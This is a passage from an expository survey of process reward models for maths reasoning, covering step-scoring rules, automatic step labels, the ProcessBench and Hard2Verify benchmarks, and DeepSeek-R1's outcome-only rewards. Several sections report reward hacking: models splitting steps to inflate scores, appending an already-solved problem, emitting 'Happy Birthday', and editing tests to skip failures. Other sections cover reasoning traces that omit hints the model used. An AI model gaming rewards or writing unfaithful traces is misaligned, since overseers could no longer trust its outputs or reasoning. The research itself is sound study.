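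The product also favours short solutions. Deleting any one of B's steps, with the other scores unchanged, raises its product to 0.52, above A's. This happens even if the argument needed that step, because removing a score $s_k$ below 1 multiplies the product by $1/s_k$. The geometric mean, $S_{\text{prod}}^{1/T}$, corrects for length. It gives A 0.87 and B 0.85, and B stays at 0.85 after the deletion. However, removing a step that scores below the mean still raises it.

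A real PRM would read the shortened solution and might lower its other scores because of the gap. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether this prevents the problem. Zheng took pools of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, deleted a necessary step from one solution but kept its final answer, and replaced another solution in the pool with the edited copy. Seven scoring models then rescored the copy, and Zheng recorded how often the winner changed.

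The winner changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven models on both datasets, by 9.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). It also changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 points, and the last step, by 12.7 points. In the 96% of cases where the edited copy had not displaced either rule's original winner, every new winner was the solution with the missing step.

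The size of the effect depended heavily on the scoring model. With InternLM2-1.8B, a general reward model adapted to score steps, the winner on GSM8K changed 32.6% of the time under the product and 5.9% under the geometric mean. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the rates were 4.0% and 3.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The choice of rule hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pools. With Qwen's scores, the product and the geometric mean each found the right answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 they found 372 and 369 respectively. They chose different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems. People comparing solutions from the ordinary pools had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. In 200 cases selected from the deletion test, they preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one. A developer who needs only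 the answer can reasonably use either rule, but one who will show the working to a student should avoid a plain product, or at least test it on solutions with deleted steps.

### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Step grading also appealed to safety researchers because it rewards reasoning that people have looked at and endorsed. Outcome feedback rewards any route to a result people like, including routes they would reject if they understood them.

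Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which could raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators instead rate each action as it happens, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not encourage it to manipulate them for a higher score.

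The drawback of this protection is that evaluators must understand the actions. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring each chip's area and power use. But grading the individual design decisions takes an expert in chip layout, and could rule out good designs that no expert understands.

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the method might prove "both more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision". The results were encouraging because safety measures often make a system less capable, but OpenAI noted that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond maths. PRMs have since spread widely. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models*, list uses in code, robotics and agents, among other areas.

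Neither early study tested the safety argument. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among solutions and never trained a model against it, so their results don't show what a model would learn from its rewards. Uesato and colleagues did train models against a PRM, but on grade-school maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They point out that this makes outcome feedback look safer than it would elsewhere. The argument matters most for tasks where bad behaviour earns reward, as it does for the assistant that manipulates its users.

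### Whether the trace is the reasoning

The argument also depends on the steps a model writes being the steps that produce its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that they might not be, since most of the computation happens in the network's internal activations. In that case, a developer could reward a model for writing reasoning that people endorse even though the model reaches its answers another way.

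In April 2025, Anthropic described a direct test in which researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and, when a model used the hint, checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A PRM could give full marks to many of the other traces, because a model that copies an answer can still write a valid derivation of it.

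The exact rates should be treated with caution because they depend on the grader and on which text it reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic graders to decide whether models had acknowledged such hints. A Claude Sonnet judge put the rate at 69.7%, and a combination of text patterns and a locally run model put it at 82.6%. The same paper found that models' private reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that their visible answers left out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues they use significantly more often than other models do.

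The hint test may also be unrepresentative, because a model given the answer doesn't need to reason. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks too long to do without writing out steps. METR's experiments suggested that the scratchpad might contain enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice.

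Evidence from models' internal activations supports the idea that a trace's influence on the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy factual questions from MMLU, the probes could predict the answer long before an LLM monitoring the trace could. The models had already settled on an answer but kept writing as though they had not. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions where the models seemed to be actually reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which plants errors in traces to test whether they change what follows, also links the trace's influence to task difficulty.

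That is fairly good news for PRMs, since hard problems are where developers most want help. But even when a trace matters as a whole, a judge may not be able to tell which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its advantage,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer from the text $s_t$ written so far, and $Q$ is that chance after step $a_t$ is added. The researchers estimated both by sampling 50 continuations from each point, as for a Monte Carlo step label.

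In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on its chance of reaching the correct answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally useful. LLM judges that read such traces picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A judge trained on the task came close to that limit on traces that ended in wrong answers, but remained far below it on traces that ended in right ones.

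For PRMs, finding the step that makes a solution fail looks feasible, but rewarding the steps that made a correct solution succeed looks much harder. A step with a low advantage may still be necessary, because nearly every continuation may contain some version of it. Du and colleagues also found that a small model's gains from longer reasoning came mainly from problems where its chance of success was high from the first step, and concluded that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. That conclusion seems too strong for the same reason. Each sampled continuation includes fresh reasoning, so a high starting chance shows that the model reliably solves the problem, not that it already has the answer.

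*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the most extreme separation between answers and traces, though in an artificial setting. Its models were trained on synthetic maths problems whose traces a program could check. When the researchers swapped the training traces between unrelated problems, the resulting model still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly but never wrote a valid trace. This supports process supervision in one respect, since it shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee valid steps. It also shows that a model can do well with steps unrelated to the problem. The paper adds that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

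How much this matters depends on how the steps are used. A student or mathematician reading a proof needs the written steps to be correct, and a PRM can check that however the model found them. A developer studying why a model acted as it did needs a faithful trace, and training on step scores could make traces less informative by rewarding whatever reads well.

Grading actions avoids much of this difficulty. Uesato and colleagues note that process feedback applies to any sequence of actions, although the steps in GSM8K were all reasoning steps. If an agent edits a test file to skip a failing test, the edit is real regardless of what the agent wrote in its trace, and a judge can grade it directly.

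## Math-Shepherd and step labels made without people

Human annotators labeled the steps in PRM800K, and doing the same for another subject would require hiring experts again. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model and an answer key.

### Counting the continuations that succeed

The method starts with a problem whose answer $a^*$ is known and a solution that a model has written in steps. To label step $t$, a program cuts the solution off after that step and passes the problem and the steps so far to a model called the completer. The completer finishes the solution $N$ times, with some randomness so that the continuations differ. The program then compares each final answer $a_j$ with $a^*$ and turns the results into a label. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds:

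$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A soft label is the share that succeed:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

The program repeats this for every step of every solution, and a PRM trains on the labels. The PRM can then grade new solutions without the completer or the correct answer.

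Wang and colleagues demonstrate their PRM on an exam question that also shows how a wrong step can get a good label. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task includes finding the 13th term. The seventh term, $18 + 6d$, must be zero, so the common difference $d$ is $-3$ and the 13th term is $-18$. The solution that the PRM picked reaches this answer, even though its second step gives the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$ instead of $108 + 15d$.

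Suppose a completer generates $N = 8$ continuations from that step. Four add the seventh term to the wrong sum and set the two sums equal, so the mistake cancels and they find $d = -3$. One corrects the mistake. The other three recalculate the seven-term sum as $126 + 21d$, which leads to $d = 2$ and a wrong 13th term of 42. Five of the eight succeed, so the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong. The trained PRM gave the step 0.85, so it also scored a wrong step highly, unless the published solution contains a misprint.

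Wang and colleagues used hard labels with $N = 8$ and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They then generated 256 solutions to each test problem with LLaMA2-70B and compared ways of choosing one of them.

| Method for picking a solution | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.0% | 39.4% |
| ORM | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 93.2% | 44.5% |

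On MATH, the PRM also did better than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to having four times as much data and partly to a mismatch between the solutions in PRM800K, which GPT-4 wrote, and those of smaller open models.

The PRM also improved reinforcement learning, raising Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an ORM raised it to 31.3%. But the PRM was then too weak to judge the improved model's solutions. When it chose among 256 of them for each MATH-500 problem, its choice was correct 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote.

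### What the label measures

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, but accuracy fell with more continuations, which seems odd for a method based on sampling.

More attempts give a wrong step more chances to be labeled correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, the probability that at least one of four continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. For eight continuations it is 83%. On hard problems, correct steps can also be labeled wrong. If the completer succeeds only one time in ten from a correct step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a label of 0.

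Soft labels become more precise as $N$ grows, but they estimate the completer's chance of success from a given step, not whether that step is correct.

The label also depends on which model completes the solution. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels on GSM8K, but a completer can be too good at recovering from earlier mistakes. *Athena* (2025) reports an experiment in which the completer was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length and reconsider. It repaired mistakes so reliably that more than 98% of steps were labeled "correct", and a PRM can learn very little from labels that are nearly all the same.

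### Progress as a reward

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that a step score should not measure correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer. They criticize scores like Math-Shepherd's, which estimate the chance of success after a step, for mixing the step's own effect with how promising the solution already was.

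Suppose a search program can keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step in solution A lowered its chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in solution B raised its chance from 30% to 50%. Ranking by chance of success keeps A, even though its latest step did harm. Setlur and colleagues would also reward progress, which is the change in the chance of success. Progress is the same as the advantage that Du and colleagues used to measure a step's importance, except that a continuation counts as a success only if its answer is right.

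Setlur and colleagues call the model that finishes the solutions the "prover" and argue that it should not be the model being trained. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm already works out the progress of the model being trained from the final reward, so adding that progress again changes nothing.

A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed from almost anywhere and hardly any step changes its chances. One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give the original model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. A chance of $q$ on one attempt then becomes $1 - (1-q)^K$. The table shows how this changes the measured effect of a step that raises $q$ from 10% to 20%.

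| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

Four attempts also worked best in the search experiments. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was the best prover even for training the 9-billion-parameter version. When the reward was instead a strong prover's plain chance of success, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover can still solve a restated problem.

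The full method adds progress to the original model's chance of success, so solution A would still get some credit for its promising start. Searching with this score was over 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an ORM. Using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning improved accuracy by over 7% compared with ORM rewards and needed about a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had beaten ORMs by only 1–2%.

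These results give developers good reason to score steps by progress when they are searching for an answer, or training a model to find one, and care only about the answer. In those cases, a wrong step that helps reach the right answer does little harm. Anyone who will rely on the steps themselves still needs a judge that checks whether they are correct.

### Finding the first mistake

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that ability directly in *ProcessBench*. They had twelve open models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions they selected had right final answers and half had wrong ones. People with doctoral-level training in maths then marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct.

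Three experts examined each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Solutions were dropped if no three experts agreed, which contributed to the loss of about 30% of the material. The remaining 3,400 cases are therefore probably clearer than typical solutions.

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, not of precision and recall. The first is how often the judge finds the exact first mistake in a flawed solution, and the second is how often it passes a sound one. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score is 7.7, while a plain average of the two accuracies would be about 50.

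The expert labels also revealed how often a right answer hides a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

This is a problem for Monte Carlo labels because a continuation that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a success, and such continuations appear to be common on harder problems. The original Math-Shepherd PRM fell from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that the ProcessBench team trained on PRM800K fell from 68.2 to 44.3, and GPT-4o, which the team prompted to look for the first mistake, fell from 79.2 to 53.5.

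### When best-of-N hides the problem

The ProcessBench team belonged to Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, which was also trying to build a PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025) describes what went wrong. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from three sources and tested each PRM in two ways. In one, the best-of-8 test, the PRM picked one of eight solutions to a problem from one of seven benchmarks.

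| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 ranking means little, because the results span only one point and a majority vote beat all three PRMs with 66.2%. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger.

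The Monte Carlo labels and the LLM judge's labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between those rows comes from the labels alone. The human labels cover different solutions, so differences in that comparison may also come from the solutions. Although the human labels came only from MATH problems, the PRM trained on them did best on both olympiad collections. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, where solutions with right answers rarely contain wrong steps.

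Best-of-N doesn't show these differences because it checks only the final answer. If a PRM detects a wrong step in a solution with the right answer, its best-of-N score doesn't improve, and the score drops if the PRM instead selects a solution with a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Math-Shepherd found the first mistake in 13.9% of them, averaged over the four sources of problems, and the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. No PRM from outside the Qwen team reached 30%.

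A 72-billion-parameter ORM from the same team scored 68.9% on best-of-8, almost level with the 69.3% of the team's final PRM of the same size. On ProcessBench, however, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3, a difference that the best-of-8 test alone would not have revealed.

Some PRMs may have come to act like ORMs. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, including Math-Shepherd, gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in over 40% of solutions. Under the product or minimum rule, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen, so these PRMs were choosing largely by the answer.

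To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The agreement is informative probably because the two methods tend to fail differently. Monte Carlo sampling misses mistakes that later steps repair, while a judge misses mistakes that look plausible.

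Hard labels did better than soft ones on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues point out that soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1, and that eight continuations give a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. They also tried requiring more than one success for a hard label of 1, and performance fell as they raised the threshold. A higher threshold rejects some wrong steps that the completer later corrects, but it also rejects correct steps in problems the completer seldom solves.

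### PRMs that write before they score

The PRMs described so far read a step and return a number. A generative PRM writes out a check of the step before judging it, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge". This sounds like an LLM judge working through a solution line by line, and Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started with such a judge in *Process Reward Models That Think*.

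Open reasoning models gave unreliable results when prompted to check each step of a solution. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Some models ignored the solution and tried to solve the problem themselves, and others looped until they ran out of tokens without giving a verdict.

Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write many checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. The kept checks covered about 8,000 steps. Training the largest model on them took four and a half hours on a single GPU.

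They called the result ThinkPRM. In one example, it checks a solution step with the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. It compares the three faces that the cut removes with the three it exposes, then accepts the step.

ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than PRMs that had the same base model but returned only numbers, even though those had trained on 712,000 step labels. It also beat the untrained LLM judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench when both could write the same number of tokens. ThinkPRM still needed human labels to filter the checks it trained on, but very few of them. Its larger drawback is that it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution, while an ordinary PRM only has to read the solution.

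In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes an analysis and a short program for each step, then reads the program's output after it is run. The step's score is the probability the model then gives to the word "Yes". For the training labels, Zhao and colleagues used a version of progress, dividing the chance of success after a step by the chance before it. They labelled the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. They then discarded about half of the solutions because an LLM judge disagreed with at least one of these labels.

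A 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored higher on ProcessBench than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM when it averaged several checks for each step. GenPRM is trained as a PRM but writes like an LLM judge. It also counts as an agent judge because it uses the output of its code in the verdict.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) also did without the answer key. An LLM checked each solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its training label. On 788 steps that the researchers marked themselves, the vote agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

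A PRM trained on the votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks by an LLM that could see the right answer. According to Rahman and colleagues, access to the answer did not produce the highest score because an LLM given the answer marks bad steps as correct in solutions that reach it and good steps as wrong in solutions that don't. Monte Carlo labels have a similar weakness.

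The researchers then used their PRMs as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the PRM that wrote out its checks averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when rewards were based on known answers. Some of those benchmarks are very small, and on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, the difference was one question. The PRM that wrote out its checks had scored slightly lower on ProcessBench than the one that gave only verdicts (65.7 to 67.5), so even a test of error-finding did not predict which PRM would be better for training.

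In that experiment, the reward was only the PRM's final yes or no on the whole solution. Rewarding individual steps led to reward hacking. One formula gave 40% of the reward for the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, and the model in training learned to split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one mistake in four steps has 75% of its steps correct, but the same solution split into sixteen steps, still with one mistake, has 94% correct. Another formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

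One reward hack appeared when the researchers did not enforce a format. The model ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM gave that problem a perfect score instead of grading the real one, and accuracy on the real task dropped almost to zero.

### Scores since 2024, and a harder test

The table puts the main ProcessBench averages together with the dates on which researchers first published them.

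| Judge | How it learned to check steps | Date | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Monte Carlo labels | December 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | Human labels (PRM800K) | December 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | December 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | December 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo labels that an LLM judge confirmed | January 2025 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Monte Carlo labels that an LLM judge confirmed | January 2025 | 78.3 |
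| ScalePRM, 14B | Majority vote of 16 checks | December 2025 | 67.5 |

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still reports Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the strongest PRM overall, although the paper's own method beat it on MATH problems. But the highest score in its comparison went to o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that was only prompted for the task. The main argument for a specialised PRM is therefore cost, since a 7-billion-parameter model that scores solutions without generating text is much cheaper to run on thousands of them.

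ProcessBench also became too easy to be a good guide to performance on the hardest problems. In *Hard2Verify* (October 2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without properly justifying it. Most of the problems are open-ended, typically asking for a proof, so a judge cannot rely on having seen the answer.

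| Judge | F1 for finding the first mistake |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 8.4 |

Qwen's PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on another task of the same kind. GPT-5 led by a wide margin, even though it had written some of the solutions it was judging.

Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges marked nearly every step correct. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps had an average of 56% and a harmonic mean of 25%, which implies that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Olympiad proofs by strong models contain few obvious arithmetic errors, and a confidently worded sentence that skips a necessary argument reads much like one that needs no argument.

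Math-Shepherd's method cannot produce training labels for such proofs, because they have no final answer for code to compare. Voting, as in ScalePRM, could be used instead because it needs no final answer, but it only removes mistakes that the checks make independently. If all 16 checks accept the same unjustified claim, the PRM is trained to accept it too.

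## DeepSeek-R1 and the case for rewarding only the final answer

While other teams worked on better step labels, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without any. *DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025, describes an initial version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its reward came entirely from two rules. The first compared the final answer with a known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. The second checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several solutions raised it to 86.7%.

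A reward that arrives only at the end still has to tell the model what to change. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a training algorithm called GRPO compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all 16 follow the format. Each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73, each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token gets the advantage of the solution it belongs to. A pointless detour in a right solution therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step. Over many questions, this misplaced credit largely averages out, because detours also appear in wrong solutions, while helpful steps appear more often in right ones. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the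 question.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

The team had tried PRMs and gave several reasons for dropping them, including that general reasoning has no obvious unit to score. The solutions in PRM800K came with one step per line, but R1-Zero's reasoning can change direction partway through. In one example it squares both sides of an equation, rearranges the result into a quartic, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. The abandoned algebra may be valid, so a labeller would have to decide whether it counts as a step and whether it or the interruption deserves credit. The choice of step boundaries also matters in training. Rahman and colleagues saw their model raise its score by splitting simple operations into many steps.

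Judging a step is also hard, even once someone has defined it. The DeepSeek team wrote that automatic labels might not be good enough and that human labels do not scale. This objection was fair in January 2025, when Math-Shepherd's PRM missed the first mistake in most flawed olympiad solutions. Of the team's objections, it has weakened the most, because reasoning models now check steps far better than the PRMs of that time did.

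The last reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to counter this takes computing power and complicates the process. This objection applies to any learned score, and the team also rejected learned ORMs for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek made two separate choices, to reward only the final answer and to compute that reward with a rule, and the worry about hacking mostly supports the second.

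DeepSeek also trained R1 on tasks that have no answer key. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an LLM judge had compared using the Arena-Hard prompt. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because here too it worried that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

R1's training also departs slightly from rewarding only the answer. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, and checking only the answer did not penalize this, so the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward depends on how the reasoning is written, although a simple rule can compute it. It made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

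It is less clear how much weight to give DeepSeek's verdict on PRMs. In its discussion, the team gives no figures for its PRM experiments and says their failure does not mean PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models. It also grants that PRMs are good at picking among finished solutions and at guiding a search. The team claims only that the benefit of PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computing, a narrower claim than the one it is known for.

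### How a sum of step scores goes wrong

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) measured reward hacking in an agent trained against a PRM. The agent improved for 400 training steps, and then its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM kept scoring it higher on validation data.

*Stop Summation* traces part of the problem to the way reinforcement learning normally combines step rewards. A step gets credit for its own reward and for everything that follows:

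$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i.$$

The table shows a real solution from training. The first three steps are analysis of the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. The PRM correctly gives negative scores to the wrong steps.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
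| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Each score in the second column is reasonable, but summing them trains the model to think about the problem and then stop. All three thinking steps get positive credit and become more likely. All six solving steps get negative credit, even the two correct ones, because mistakes follow them.

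The remedy is to give each step the lowest score from that point on, up to the worst step, and nothing after it. Steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get 0. In practice the method multiplies each score by a weight,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i,$$

and then sums as usual. A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$, which spreads the weight more evenly. Every step in the failed solution now becomes less likely, as it would under an answer check, but the first wrong step becomes less likely by the largest amount. A model also can't earn a higher total just by adding good steps around a bad one.

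The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum score instead, the paper reports that the best saved version averaged 49.3%, although the five scores it lists average 48.3%. Training only on whether the final answer was correct also gave 48.3%, but training with the minimum PRM score reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps.

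So a model trained with a PRM that had no access to the answers matched one trained with an answer check, and it learned faster, a better result than DeepSeek's account would suggest. But the hacking was only delayed. At step 270, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy dropped sharply, as the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening can score well even if no solution follows. The reported results come from the best version saved during training, which a developer without known answers would have trouble identifying.

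Supplying answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The mixture also beat the next-best reward with the other two base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

Answer checks can fail too. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps.

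### A theorem about totals

Reward hacking is a practical objection to step scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether step rewards in principle let a model learn from less data.

In their setting, a learner has $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each and knows only the total reward for each run. It looks for a step-reward function $\hat{r}$ whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. The theorem bounds the error when the learner uses $\hat{r}$ to predict the average total reward, $J(\pi)$, of some new way of acting, $\pi$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor,

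$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded runs did. Standard methods that use every step's reward also need data in proportion to $C$. Knowing only the totals therefore increases the data needed by a factor that grows as a power of $H$, rather than exponentially as researchers had expected.

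This is surprising because an overestimate at one step could offset an underestimate at another. The proof rules this out using states that many runs enter and leave by different routes. For the totals to be right for every combination of routes, the error before such a state must be nearly the same whichever route a run took to reach it.

The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the recorded runs include what a good policy would do. It also assumes that the future depends only on the current state and action, which fits language models badly.

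Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, the choices in the recorded runs were random, and the best policy always takes the first choice. If all runs share the same ten states, each correct choice appears in half of the runs and $C$ is 2. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ once never reach the same state again. Ten correct choices in a row appear in one run out of 1,024, which raises $C$ to 1,024 and requires 512 times as many runs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss language models that treat each token as an action. The comparison with step rewards still holds formally, since the usual guarantees for step rewards also weaken as $C$ grows. But if both methods need an impractical amount of data, their formal similarity doesn't show which works better on the data a developer has.

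The theorem is also about earning the total reward, not about whether the reasoning is valid. In the face-mask problem that Uesato and colleagues reported, the solution claims that there are "2 days in a day" but still gets full reward because its final answer is correct. A person who marks that step wrong adds information that the total reward doesn't contain.

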